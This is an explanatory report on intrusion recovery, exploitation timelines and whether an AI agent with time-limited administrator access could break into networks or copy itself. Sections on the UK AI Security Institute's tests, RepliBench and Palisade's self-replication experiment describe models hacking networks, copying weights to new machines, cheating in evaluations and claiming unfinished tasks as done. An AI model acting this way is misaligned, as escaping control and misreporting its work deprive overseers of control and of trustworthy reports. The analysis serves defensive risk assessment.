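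Recovery takes the most work when intruders have taken control of the login system. Kutscher describes cases in which they copied the database that protects every password in the organisation, or gained the power to issue login certificates. Resetting passwords then doesn't shut them out, because they hold the keys the reset depends on. The organisation may have to rebuild its login system from scratch while its operations remain disrupted, which can stretch recovery from days to weeks. If its email and chat use the same logins, staff also need another way to talk to each other, since the intruders may be reading their messages.

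Recovery can restore the intruder's access. Kutscher reports that some groups plant backdoors in the tools and templates that organisations use to rebuild their machines, so that each rebuilt machine contains one too. To avoid this, Mandiant recommends a separate recovery environment where staff can check restored systems before reconnecting them.

The shop could have a similar problem with its backups. If it discovers the second administrator account the next morning, it can restore the backup it made before the repair and lose a few hours of orders. If it takes five weeks to notice, every backup since the repair contains the account, and restoring an older one would lose five weeks of orders. The shop would probably prefer to keep the current database, delete the account and check everything the account could have changed. That would save the orders, but it would take longer and leave more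 doubt about whether the shop had found every change.

Nevada has published the cost of its recovery from a ransomware attack. A state employee mistakenly downloaded malicious software as early as May 2025, according to AP's *Nevada ransomware attack started months before it was discovered, per report*. The state discovered the intrusion on 24 August, when the intruders deleted backup volumes and launched their ransomware, KTNV reported. By then they had reached a server that stored passwords.

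Nevada refused to pay the ransom and restored its services in 28 days, according to the governor's office (Meny, 2025, *Nevada completes 28-day recovery from statewide cyber incident*). The Nevada Independent reported that the state spent more than $1.3 million on outside help and more than $200,000 on over 4,200 hours of employee overtime. Insurance paid for the recovery, but in the meantime residents could not get driving licences and employers could not run background checks on new staff. In its own report, the state described 28 days as quick for an attack this sophisticated. It had recovered about 90% of the affected data and was still reviewing the rest in November.

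## How likely is it that an exploitable flaw is open during the window?

If an organisation uses about 1% of the software that attackers exploit, there is roughly a 0.1% chance in any given hour that attackers start exploiting a new flaw in its software. The chance that it already has an older, unpatched flaw is far higher and may exceed 90%. Either kind of flaw could let the shop's agent do more in its half-hour than its role permits, or let an outsider in while the agent's powerful credential exists.

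These estimates depend on how soon attackers exploit flaws and how long organisations take to patch them. Security companies publish plenty of data on the first, but their headline figures seem to contradict each other.

### Why one company reports −7 days and another 80

Time-to-exploit is the interval between a flaw's disclosure or patch and its first known exploitation. It is negative when exploitation comes first.

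Mandiant's figure, given by Kutscher, is the lowest, with an estimated mean of −7 days from patch release to first exploitation for 2025. According to Help Net Security, the mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024. A negative mean doesn't prove Kutscher's conclusion that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists, though it may be true. For example, if attackers first used five flaws at −60, −5, 0, 5 and 25 days from the patch, the mean would be −7 days, but the median would be 0 and only two of the five attacks would have come before the patch. Without the flaw at −60 days, the mean would be +6.25 days.

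Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that 97 of the 138 exploited flaws in Mandiant's 2023 study, or 70%, were zero-days, meaning attackers used them before a patch was available. The share had been 61% or 62% in earlier years, according to CPO Magazine. Yet the mean time to exploitation in 2023 was five days after the patch, so the share of zero-days is a better guide than the mean to how often patching comes too late.

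The security company Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) measures the time from a flaw's publication to its addition to a public list, kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), of flaws with evidence of use in real attacks. The median was 5.0 days for 2025, down from 8.5 in 2024. The report includes only flaws that were new that year, scored at least 7 out of 10 for severity, and later reached CISA's list. The mean for the 2025 flaws was 28.5 days, so a minority took much longer than five days.

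Rapid7's method has two opposing biases. It makes the interval too long because CISA can list a flaw only after someone has noticed an attack. But it also makes the typical interval look too short, since a 2026 report cannot include a flaw from 2025 that attackers first use in 2028. The median for 2025 will probably rise as these slower cases are added.

The highest figure is in *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) by VulnCheck, a company that collects evidence of exploitation. It gives a median of 80 days from a flaw's publication to known exploitation, down from 120 days in 2025. The median covers 495 flaws of any age for which evidence of exploitation first emerged between January and June. Of these, 148 had been public for more than a year, including 55 for more than four years. Rapid7's annual figure would exclude all 148.

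Other companies' data look more like Rapid7's. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) uses attack reports from a network of servers. Of the 332 exploited flaws it tracked from late 2024 to mid-2026, attackers tried 36% within a day of publication and another 27% within a week. CrowdSec sends its servers detection rules for new flaws, so it is well placed to see early attacks on them but probably less likely to notice the first attack on an obscure older flaw. Pogorelec's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) reports newer Rapid7 figures for July to September 2026. For 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity, the average time from disclosure to exploitation was three days.

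| Source | Result | Clock starts | Clock stops | Flaws included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher (Mandiant) | Mean of −7 days, 2025 | Patch | First known exploitation | Exploited flaws that Google and Mandiant track |
| Rapid7 | Median of 5.0 days, 2025 | Publication | Addition to CISA's list | Severe flaws published that year |
| Pogorelec (Rapid7) | Mean of 3 days, third quarter of 2026 | Disclosure | Exploitation | 43 newly exploited severe flaws |
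| VulnCheck | Median of 80 days, first half of 2026 | Publication | Earliest evidence of exploitation | 495 flaws of any age |
| CrowdSec | 63% within a week, late 2024 to mid-2026 | Publication | First attack on its network | 332 flaws it tracked |

The starting date affects time-to-exploit as much as the choice of flaws does. Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* finds that a flaw takes an average of 15 days to appear in the US National Vulnerability Database, which many scanning tools rely on. Suppose a vendor announces and patches a flaw on 1 March, attackers first use it on 10 March, CISA lists it on 14 March, and the database includes it on 16 March. Time-to-exploit is nine days by Mandiant's method, which counts to the first attack, and 13 days by Rapid7's annual method, which counts to the CISA listing. For a defender who waits for the database, it is −6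 days, because the attacks began six days before the flaw appeared there.

These findings don't conflict much. When attackers want a new and serious flaw, they often exploit it within days or before the patch. They also keep finding uses for flaws that have been public for months or years, and VulnCheck's median includes those.

### Are attackers getting faster?

VulnCheck's median fell by a third, which suggests that attackers are getting faster. But the share of known exploited vulnerabilities that attackers used on or before the day of publication also fell. It was 28.96% in 2025, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), and 23.43% in the first half of 2026. If attackers were getting faster at every stage, this share should have risen.

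The detailed counts show how both numbers could fall. The share of flaws that attackers first used between one day and one month after publication rose from 9% to 15%, while the share more than a year old fell from 36% to 30%. This shift toward newer flaws lowered the median, even though zero-days became no more common.

Not every flaw in the 23.43% is a zero-day. A vendor may fix a flaw quietly, and the flaw may get its public identifier only when somebody notices an attack. The time between publication and exploitation can then be zero even if a patch has existed for months. VulnCheck itself published the identifiers for 81 of the 884 flaws in its 2025 count.

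VulnCheck also found that about 200 flaws became known exploited vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 196 in its 2024 data and 194 in its 2025 data. The number of flaws exploited early therefore held steady, even though many more flaws were published.

### Most flaws are never known to be exploited

All of these figures cover only flaws that are known to have been exploited, which are a small minority, so the five-day median doesn't predict how soon attackers will exploit a typical new flaw. In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws newly known to have been exploited was 1.4% of the number published, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. The 1.4% is a ratio of two counts, not the share of new flaws that were exploited, because many of the exploited flaws were from earlier years.

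Google's estimate is lower still. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that attackers had exploited 0.23% of the flaws disclosed between January and August 2026. This figure excludes older flaws, and Google recognises far fewer cases than VulnCheck does. In 2025, Google recorded 127 exploited flaws, while CISA added 245 to its list and VulnCheck found 884. VulnCheck's total includes many add-ons for website software, which CISA often leaves out because its list concentrates on products that matter to the US government.

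Publicity doesn't reliably identify the dangerous flaws either. In Mandiant's study of 2023, 58% of the flaws that received media coverage had no known exploitation. Neither did 72% of the flaws for which someone had published a working demonstration or exploit.

These numbers are too low by an unknown amount because some exploitation is discovered late. Google Cloud acknowledged in an earlier analysis that the date of first exploitation is often not public, and that attackers had probably used some flaws before anyone noticed. True times-to-exploit are therefore also shorter than recorded. The recent data are the least complete, because attackers may not use a flaw published in June 2026 until 2028. For this reason, VulnCheck says it is too early to tell whether exploitation will catch up with the surge in published flaws.

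A catalogue can also grow because more people are looking for attacks. CrowdSec became a major source for VulnCheck during 2025 and was the first to report exploitation of 64 of the 495 flaws in the first half of 2026. Some of those attacks might have gone unrecorded two years earlier.

### What AI has changed so far

AI has greatly increased the number of flaws that people find. Google counted 5,045 disclosures in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. It is less clear how much AI has increased exploitation.

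VulnCheck identified 1,061 published flaws that people had found with AI and knew of attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%. The rate for all flaws is about the same, and VulnCheck concludes that the danger has been real but modest and that much of the talk about it was hype. But researchers found and reported most of the AI-found flaws so that vendors could fix them. The 1.3% is therefore weak evidence about flaws that attackers find with their own AI tools, since attackers don't report them. Markovic adds that public records undercount even the flaws that defenders find with AI, because AI discoveries have no standard label and cloud companies often fix their own services without publishing anything.

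Google's more recent data show a sharper rise in exploitation. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, or about 18 a month, compared with 11 a month in 2025. The number it rates as high risk rose from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in those eight months. Google's researchers attribute most of the growth to flaws that already had patches. They think attackers may be using AI to work out quickly how to exploit such flaws, but they do not claim to have shown this.

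One of their examples shows that the software organisations use to provide and control elevated access can itself have an exploitable flaw. An AI research agent found one in BeyondTrust's Privileged Remote Access and Remote Support products. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were using it within a week.

Rapid7 found that AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked between July and September 2026. In the documented cases, people still chose the targets, and AI helped with tactics and execution. Christiaan Beek, who leads Rapid7's intelligence team, told Pogorelec that AI's discovery of flaws has risen sharply but a matching rise in exploitation "hasn't materialized". The 8% is probably a lower bound, because victims can't always tell whether an attacker used AI.

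Evidence of more autonomous attacks has started to appear. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first time the company caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. In November 2026, Markovic's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* reported that Google and Mandiant had found an AI framework exploiting patched flaws without human input. Two cases can't establish a rate, but they make it risky to assume that the reassuring figures from the first half of 2026 will hold. An agent's skill at finding and using flaws, which tests measure directly, matters more to the shop than how often criminals use AI.

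### The chance of coinciding with a new flaw

VulnCheck's 495 newly exploited flaws emerged over 181 days, or 4,344 hours. That is about 0.114 an hour worldwide, or one every nine hours. If 1% of them affect software that a particular organisation uses, the rate for that organisation is 0.00114 an hour:

expected new exploited flaws = 0.114 × share that affects the organisation × hours of access

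A one-hour access window has about a 0.1% chance of coinciding with a new exploitable flaw. A year of standing access would coincide with about ten. The shop's repairs take a total of 12 hours a year.

| Elevated access | Expected new exploited flaws | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One half-hour repair | 0.0006 | 0.06% |
| One hour | 0.0011 | 0.11% |
| Twelve hours a year | 0.014 | 1.4% |
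| All year | 10 | Almost certain |

At this rate, the shop would run repairs for about 73 years before one coincided with a new exploited flaw. This large benefit of just-in-time access doesn't depend on anyone noticing the flaw.

The 1% share is illustrative. A small organisation may use far less of the affected software, and a large company with thousands of products may use more. The chance scales with the share, so at 5% it would be about 0.6% in each hour.

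The calculation also assumes that new flaws arrive at a steady rate, but VulnCheck's monthly count in 2025 ranged from 32 in January to 165 in June. Even June's count works out to only 0.23 an hour, about twice the rate in the example. Undiscovered exploitation could matter more. If the true number of exploited flaws were ten times the recorded number, a one-hour window would have a 1.1% chance of coinciding with a new one.

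The assumption that access windows and new flaws are unrelated is more doubtful. Organisations often grant elevated access to install an urgent patch, and those windows open just when attackers are most interested in the flaw. The 0.1% figure applies to routine work such as the database repair and would be much too low for an emergency update.

A new flaw during the window doesn't necessarily make an attack possible, because it might be in a program that neither the agent nor an outsider can reach. Intruders also often get in without exploiting a flaw. Exploits were the way in for 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025. In Rapid7's investigations, exploits accounted for 24.6%, compared with 43.9% for valid accounts with weak or missing login checks.

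### Flaws that are already there

An agent can use a flaw that the shop should have patched last month, so no new flaw has to become known during its half-hour. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that organisations take a median of 87 days to patch known exploited vulnerabilities. Attackers keep using such flaws after the patch comes out. Help Net Security describes a flaw in Microsoft SharePoint that at least two groups exploited before the patch in July 2025 and three more groups exploited after it.

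The number of these flaws open at any moment depends on how quickly they arrive and how long each one stays open:

open flaws = new flaws per day × days until the organisation patches each one

With ten new exploited flaws a year and 87 days to patch each one, an organisation would have an average of 2.4 open at any time. If the flaws arrive independently, the chance that at least one is open at a random moment is about 91%. This assumes a 1% share and treats the 87 days as an average that starts when exploitation becomes known. With a 0.1% share, which may be more realistic for a small shop, the chance falls to about 21%. That is still thousands of times the chance, at the same 0.1% share, that a new exploited flaw will appear during the repair.

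Faster patching makes an open flaw much less likely. VulnCheck cites a CISA directive that recommends patching especially dangerous flaws within as little as three days. An organisation that patched every exploited flaw within three days would have one open about 8% of the time, instead of 91%.

Flaws that the organisation doesn't know about are harder to count. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 zero-days in 2025, but only those that somebody had detected and disclosed. The monthly average rose from eight in 2025 to 11 in the first eight months of 2026. Many more flaws exist that nobody has exploited yet. Most of the 10,740 flaws that became public in August 2026 were presumably already in the software in July, when defenders had no patch for them.

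The number of flaws found by AI hints at how many may still be open. Anthropic said in May 2026 that its Claude model had produced 23,019 findings in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding software flaws. VulnCheck could trace only 126 of them to published flaws. Some findings may be trivial or mistaken, and vendors may have quietly fixed others. But if even a tenth are real and still open, about 2,300 flaws are missing from all the statistics on exploitation.

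Shortening the window doesn't make any of these existing flaws less likely to be present. If the shop cut an hour of access to five minutes, the chance of coinciding with a newly exploited flaw would fall from about 0.1% to 0.01%, but any flaw already in its database software would be there for all five minutes.

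## What do tests show an agent can do in a limited time, and could it copy itself?

In November 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-defended simulated company network in all 12 of its attempts, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours, about 31 times the shop's half-hour access window. Even the fastest attempt took more than five hours, so a half-hour limit would have stopped all 12. But that network was probably much harder to break into than a small shop's, and nobody had given the agent administrator rights.

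Other researchers have tested whether an agent could copy itself to another computer. Such a copy would keep working after the original's access expired.

### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. AISI estimates cyber security time horizons using self-contained tasks in which the agent has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. It timed human experts on more than a third of these tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It runs a model on all the tasks and calculates the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time.

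For example, a model might solve 95% of the tasks that take an expert five minutes, 80% of those that take 16 minutes and 40% of those that take two hours. Its 80% horizon would therefore be 16 minutes, though it could often do much longer tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 16 minutes as the horizon for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. Doubling every 4.7 months makes the horizon almost six times as long in a year, compared with less than three times at the earlier rate. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. In May, AISI could not yet tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start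 of a faster trend.

The models' time horizons were hard to measure partly because the test was almost too easy for them. Only six tasks took an expert eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, which shows that it had a long time horizon but doesn't establish the exact length.

The 4.7-month figure doesn't depend heavily on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures horizons for software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a third estimate, of 5.7 months since 2024, from the research firm Lyptus, which tested ten security professionals for comparison. The three groups used different tasks, so their rough agreement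 is reassuring, but their methods were similar enough that one flaw could affect all three estimates.

Cheating might be one such flaw. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the answer by a shortcut hasn't shown that it can do the work, so some of the measured horizons may be too long.

### Human hours, elapsed time and tokens

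A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a human expert. A model with a 14-hour horizon might take one hour or 30 to finish a task that takes an expert 14, so the shop can't compare a horizon directly with its 30-minute window. An agent with a long horizon might complete two hours of an expert's work before the window closes, while one with a horizon of a few minutes might fail at a ten-minute task however long it had.

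Most cyber tests limit how many tokens an agent can use rather than how long it can run. Tokens are the fragments of text, often shorter than a word, that a model reads and writes. AISI notes that evaluators may also cap an agent's steps, time or spending to keep tests affordable and comparable. The institute allowed 2.5 million tokens per task for its 4.7-month estimate.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published around the start of July 2026, reports that raising that limit to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon of the best models from about two hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is probably a slight extrapolation, since the longest task took an expert 12 hours. With the larger budget, progress over the past year also looked about 60% faster. The 4.7-month doubling time therefore partly reflects the budget the institute chose.

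A small token budget limits agents most on long tasks. According to AISI, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. About 8% of AISI's cyber tasks were solved only by agents with at least 10 million tokens.

The institute also has a larger test called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens, which is 12 times the usual limit of 2.5 million. Under the usual limit, even a model able to complete the attack with more tokens would have failed.

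*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on The Last Ones and on a simulated attack on industrial equipment. Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The best attempt at The Last Ones covered less than half of the expert's work. AISI reports that by May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts.

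In an access window, the agent is subject to both limits:

tokens the agent can use = tokens per minute × minutes of access, or its token budget, whichever is smaller

An agent's token budget can run out before its access does. Suppose the shop's agent has a budget of 2.5 million tokens and half an hour of access. If it uses 50,000 tokens a minute, it will have used 1.5 million when its access ends. If it uses 200,000 a minute, it will run out after 12.5 minutes and be unable to use the remaining 17.5. Both speeds are illustrative.

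Time limits are also less effective against several agents working at once, because ten agents can use ten times as many tokens as one in the same half-hour. AISI distinguishes between using tokens on one long attempt, which lets an agent explore and fix its mistakes, and using them on several shorter attempts in parallel. Parallel attempts may not help with a job in which each step depends on the last, but they raise the chance that at least one agent succeeds at a short job. An organisation that wants to limit agents' total work must therefore limit tokens or spending as well as time.

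### The hardest network so far

The tests at the end of 2026 give elapsed times as well as success rates. Zero Energy, the network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into, imitates an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike in The Last Ones, the designers planted no weak route for a model to find. AISI spent five months on it and expected it to stay difficult for much longer than it did.

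| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No successful run | No successful run |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, so the best models went from failing every attempt to succeeding every time within about five months. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the older model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. The two Astra models treated the network as a research problem, testing hypotheses and building their own tools. The institute had not seen this approach in its earlier simulated networks.

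GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models cost roughly $10 an hour, so a $5 spending limit would have stopped a typical run after about half an hour, much like the shop's time limit.

Agents may get closer to finishing within the half-hour limit. GPT-6.2 Astra was 2.8 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra, and three or four more improvements of that size would bring the median time to about half an hour. Those improvements may not happen, and some delays, such as waiting for other programs to respond, may be hard to reduce. But an organisation that chose a 12-hour window because GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours would already have lost most of its margin, and some of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would have finished within the window.

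AISI disabled the safeguards that normally make these models refuse to help with hacking, so the results don't show how the public versions behave. According to Thesis9, a configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the test's designers intended. The models had no login credentials but were in roughly the position of an intruder who already had a foothold. The test is therefore a poorer measure of breaking in from outside, but arguably a better guide to access windows, since an agent that has been granted access also starts inside the network.

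The models had no internet access, and the network was smaller than most companies' networks, with no cloud systems or real users. It had automated security controls but no security team to watch for intruders and respond. We therefore can't infer from the 15.4-hour median whether GPT-6.2 Astra could go unnoticed for that long. Human intruders often do, but an agent that runs many experiments on a network might attract attention sooner, and a defender could then cut off its access or fix the flaw it was using.

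*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the research organisation RAND, also recommends tests with active defenders. In RAND's tests, one model saved time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the target. So if the shop doesn't undo the effects of one misused access window, an agent may need less time in the next.

### RepliBench

Autonomous replication means an AI system sets up working copies of itself on other computers without human help. In 2023, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center studied a broader ability they named "autonomous replication and adaptation", which covers acquiring resources, creating copies and adapting to unfamiliar problems. They warned that once a system can do all this, limiting what else it can do may become much harder.

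In April 2025, AISI published *RepliBench*, a more detailed set of tests that divides replication into four parts. The agent must obtain resources such as money or computing power, obtain a copy of its own model weights (the files of learned numbers that make up a trained model), run the copy on new computers, and keep it running outside human control.

The benchmark contains 20 families of tasks. It has 86 individual tasks according to one of its figures, but 65 according to the accompanying text. The tasks include signing up for a cloud computing account, passing an identity check and setting up copies across a group of machines. The institute ran everything in a sandbox and, where it could, simulated outside services such as payment companies.

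For each family, the institute reported a score called pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and above 50% on the hardest version of nine of them.

A score above 50% sounds as though the model usually succeeds, but ten attempts make a big difference. If a model succeeds in 7% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, then:

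chance of at least one success in ten = 1 − 0.93¹⁰ = 52%

An agent with half an hour of access might have time for only one attempt. A failed attempt on a real system might also raise an alarm.

The models did best when they could follow a clear procedure, such as renting a suitable computer from a cloud provider. They completely failed the identity check, which required a selfie and a matching photo of an identity document. AISI expected models to get better at this soon, because better image generators had appeared after the tests. The models also struggled to get weights past realistic security and to set up copies that would keep running reliably.

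Some failures may have had little to do with ability, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model couldn't do the task. Some models claimed to have finished a task without taking any action. Others noticed that they were in a simulation and then refused to continue, or skipped parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious.

By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time on a subset of 11 of the 20 evaluations, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December. The best model from early 2023 had scored below 5%. The newer models were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at setting up copies and keeping them running. AISI thought these models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

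### Why passing the parts does not prove the whole

Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of succeeding at each of RepliBench's four parts. If the parts are independent and the agent gets one attempt at each, its chance of completing all four is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. The chance is higher if success at one part makes success at the next more likely, or if the agent can retry, although retries take time.

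To copy itself, the agent also has to combine the parts. When each part is tested separately, the agent can start with everything it needs. In a real attempt, it might obtain a computer too small for its weights, or run out of money before the copy is ready. It would also have to avoid detection throughout.

AISI argues that a model that fails any of the component tasks probably can't replicate, as long as the four parts are all necessary, but it doesn't claim that a model that passes them all can replicate. A model that fails might still replicate by a route AISI didn't think of, or with a person's help on the part it can't do.

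### A test from start to finish

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, May 2026) reports a test of the whole process of breaking into a computer and starting a copy there. The researchers told each agent to do this on a deliberately vulnerable target, and counted an attempt as successful if the copied model responded to requests on the new machine.

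| Agent's model | Model it copied | Attempts | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
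| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Anthropic's Claude models improved from 6% to 81% in nine months. The samples are small, so the rates are uncertain. GPT-5.4's true rate, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 50%. But uncertainty of that size could not explain the Claude models' improvement.

GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so it produced a working copy in only 15% of all its attempts. The success rates in the table, which exclude refusals, are the better guide to what a model can do. Rates that include refusals are closer to what somebody who asked for a copy would get. Neither rate measures how often an agent would try to copy itself without instructions.

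The evidence on whether models try to copy themselves is mixed. By December 2025, AISI had seen no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously. But Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than half of the tested models attempted it when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of computers.

Breaking in was often easier than making the copy work. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64% of its attempts but produced a working copy in only 19%. In many of the failures, the agent responsible for the copying never found the model files. Testing the steps separately is therefore a problem, because the success rate for breaking in would have been a poor guide to whether a copy would result.

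Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. Starting from working copies, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of attempts at a second target and 6% of attempts at a third. Multiplying these rates by its 19% success rate at the first target gives a chance of about one in 1,000 that it would make three copies in a row with one attempt at each.

Qwen3.6-27B nevertheless completed such a chain on rented computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave it one instruction and then didn't intervene. It made three successive copies in 2 hours 41 minutes, averaging about 54 minutes each. At that pace, the shop's half-hour window would usually close before the first copy was running. A three-hour window would be long enough for all three, and cancelling the original agent's access afterwards would not stop the copies.

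Each target had a single weakness and no defences. Each also had the expensive chips that a model of this size needs, which most computers lack. If every copy kept making new ones at the same pace, their number would double about every 54 minutes, slower than the Code Red worm in 2001 and far slower than Slammer. Unlike those worms, the agents could work out how to exploit a different flaw at each target.

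Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a Swiss business school, called the result "a worm with a planner attached" in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant, told Live Science that criminals using agents for familiar kinds of attack are a more immediate concern than models spreading on their own. But the ability to self-replicate would also help a criminal who deliberately released such an agent.

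### Copying a model or restarting an agent

In the Palisade test, the researchers gave the Claude and GPT agents Qwen's weights to copy because the agents could not reach their own, which are on their developers' servers. Claude Opus 4.6 set up working copies of Qwen rather than of itself.

Besides a model, an agent has instructions, a program that lets it use tools, and often a memory of its earlier work. If somebody moved these to another computer and connected them to the same rented model, the agent could continue its task without anyone copying the model's weights.

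A copy of the weights needs a lot of storage and powerful chips, but once it is running it doesn't depend on the developer. Air and colleagues point out that defenders would have to disable every copy. The other kind of copy, a restarted agent, needs only an ordinary computer and a paid account, but it stops working if the model's provider closes the account.

A restarted agent is a more realistic concern for the shop than copied weights. The shop rents its model, so administrator rights to the database don't give the agent access to the weights. Those rights might let it save its instructions, its notes and anything it had learned about the shop's systems for a restarted agent to use. The shop and the model's provider could still stop the restarted agent if they noticed it.

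Open-weight models make copying easier because anyone can download them. In some of the Palisade runs, the agent downloaded Qwen's weights from Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, instead of copying them from its own machine, though no one had suggested doing so. Securing the original files doesn't stop an agent from getting the weights if the same files are public.

In July 2026, AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If replication follows the same pattern, an open-weight model could have matched Claude Opus 4.6's 81% by September.

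### How long it takes to move the weights

The weights of a large private model are hard to steal quickly because there is so much data. The transfer time is:

seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ speed in bits per second

A byte contains eight bits, so one terabyte is 8 trillion bits. Transferring a terabyte takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second. At 10 megabits (10 million bits) per second, it takes 800,000 seconds, or about nine days.

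| Data | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's instructions and memory | 1 megabyte | Less than a hundredth of a second | 0.8 seconds |
| Weights in the Palisade test | 119 gigabytes | 16 minutes | 26 hours |
| A large model's weights | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9 days |

The one-megabyte and one-terabyte sizes are illustrative. Casanova-Mazet gave Live Science the 119-gigabyte figure.

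In half an hour, a connection of one gigabit per second can carry 225 gigabytes, enough for the weights in the Palisade test. At 10 megabits per second, it can carry only 2.25 gigabytes, or about 0.2% of a terabyte. A short window therefore protects large files much better if the organisation also limits the speed of outbound transfers.

Anthropic explained its reasons for such limits in May 2025, when it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include measures against the theft of model weights. The weights are so large that a limit on outgoing traffic makes stealing them slow. An unusually large transfer also stands out, so security systems can detect and block it. Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and expected eventually to lower them until even an intruder who had seriously compromised its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before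 someone noticed.

The limit doesn't have to interfere much with a model's ordinary work. A thousand words of English take up about six kilobytes, so a 10-megabit connection can carry about 200 documents of that length every second. A company with millions of customers needs more capacity, but its model's answers are still tiny compared with the model's weights.

A limit on transfer speed helps only if someone notices the transfer before it finishes. Nine days is less than the 14 days that the typical intrusion in Mandiant's data went undetected. In 14 days, an intruder sending data at 10 megabits per second could remove about 1.5 terabytes, although a steady transfer of that size should be easier to spot than most intrusions.

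The same limit protects the shop much less. If the shop has 100,000 customers and keeps one kilobyte of information about each, the whole customer list is 100 megabytes. At 10 megabits per second, an agent could copy it out in 80 seconds. Copying a password would take a tiny fraction of a second.

### Keeping a copy running

The Palisade researchers ended their experiment after the third copy, which was still working and could have attacked another target, though nobody was trying to find it. A copy on a stolen computer would last only until the owner noticed it, and a large model is hard to overlook because it occupies expensive chips that the owner presumably bought for another purpose. Watkins told Live Science that a model as powerful as Mythos cannot feasibly replicate itself at present because of the resources it would need.

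A copy could instead run on a rented computer, but it would need a steady supply of money and might have to prove its identity to a bank or cloud provider. RepliBench tested a simplified identity check, and the Palisade test didn't include one. Real companies can also ask more questions later or close an account after a complaint. Neither test followed a copy for weeks while people tried to shut it down, so there is little evidence on how long one would survive.

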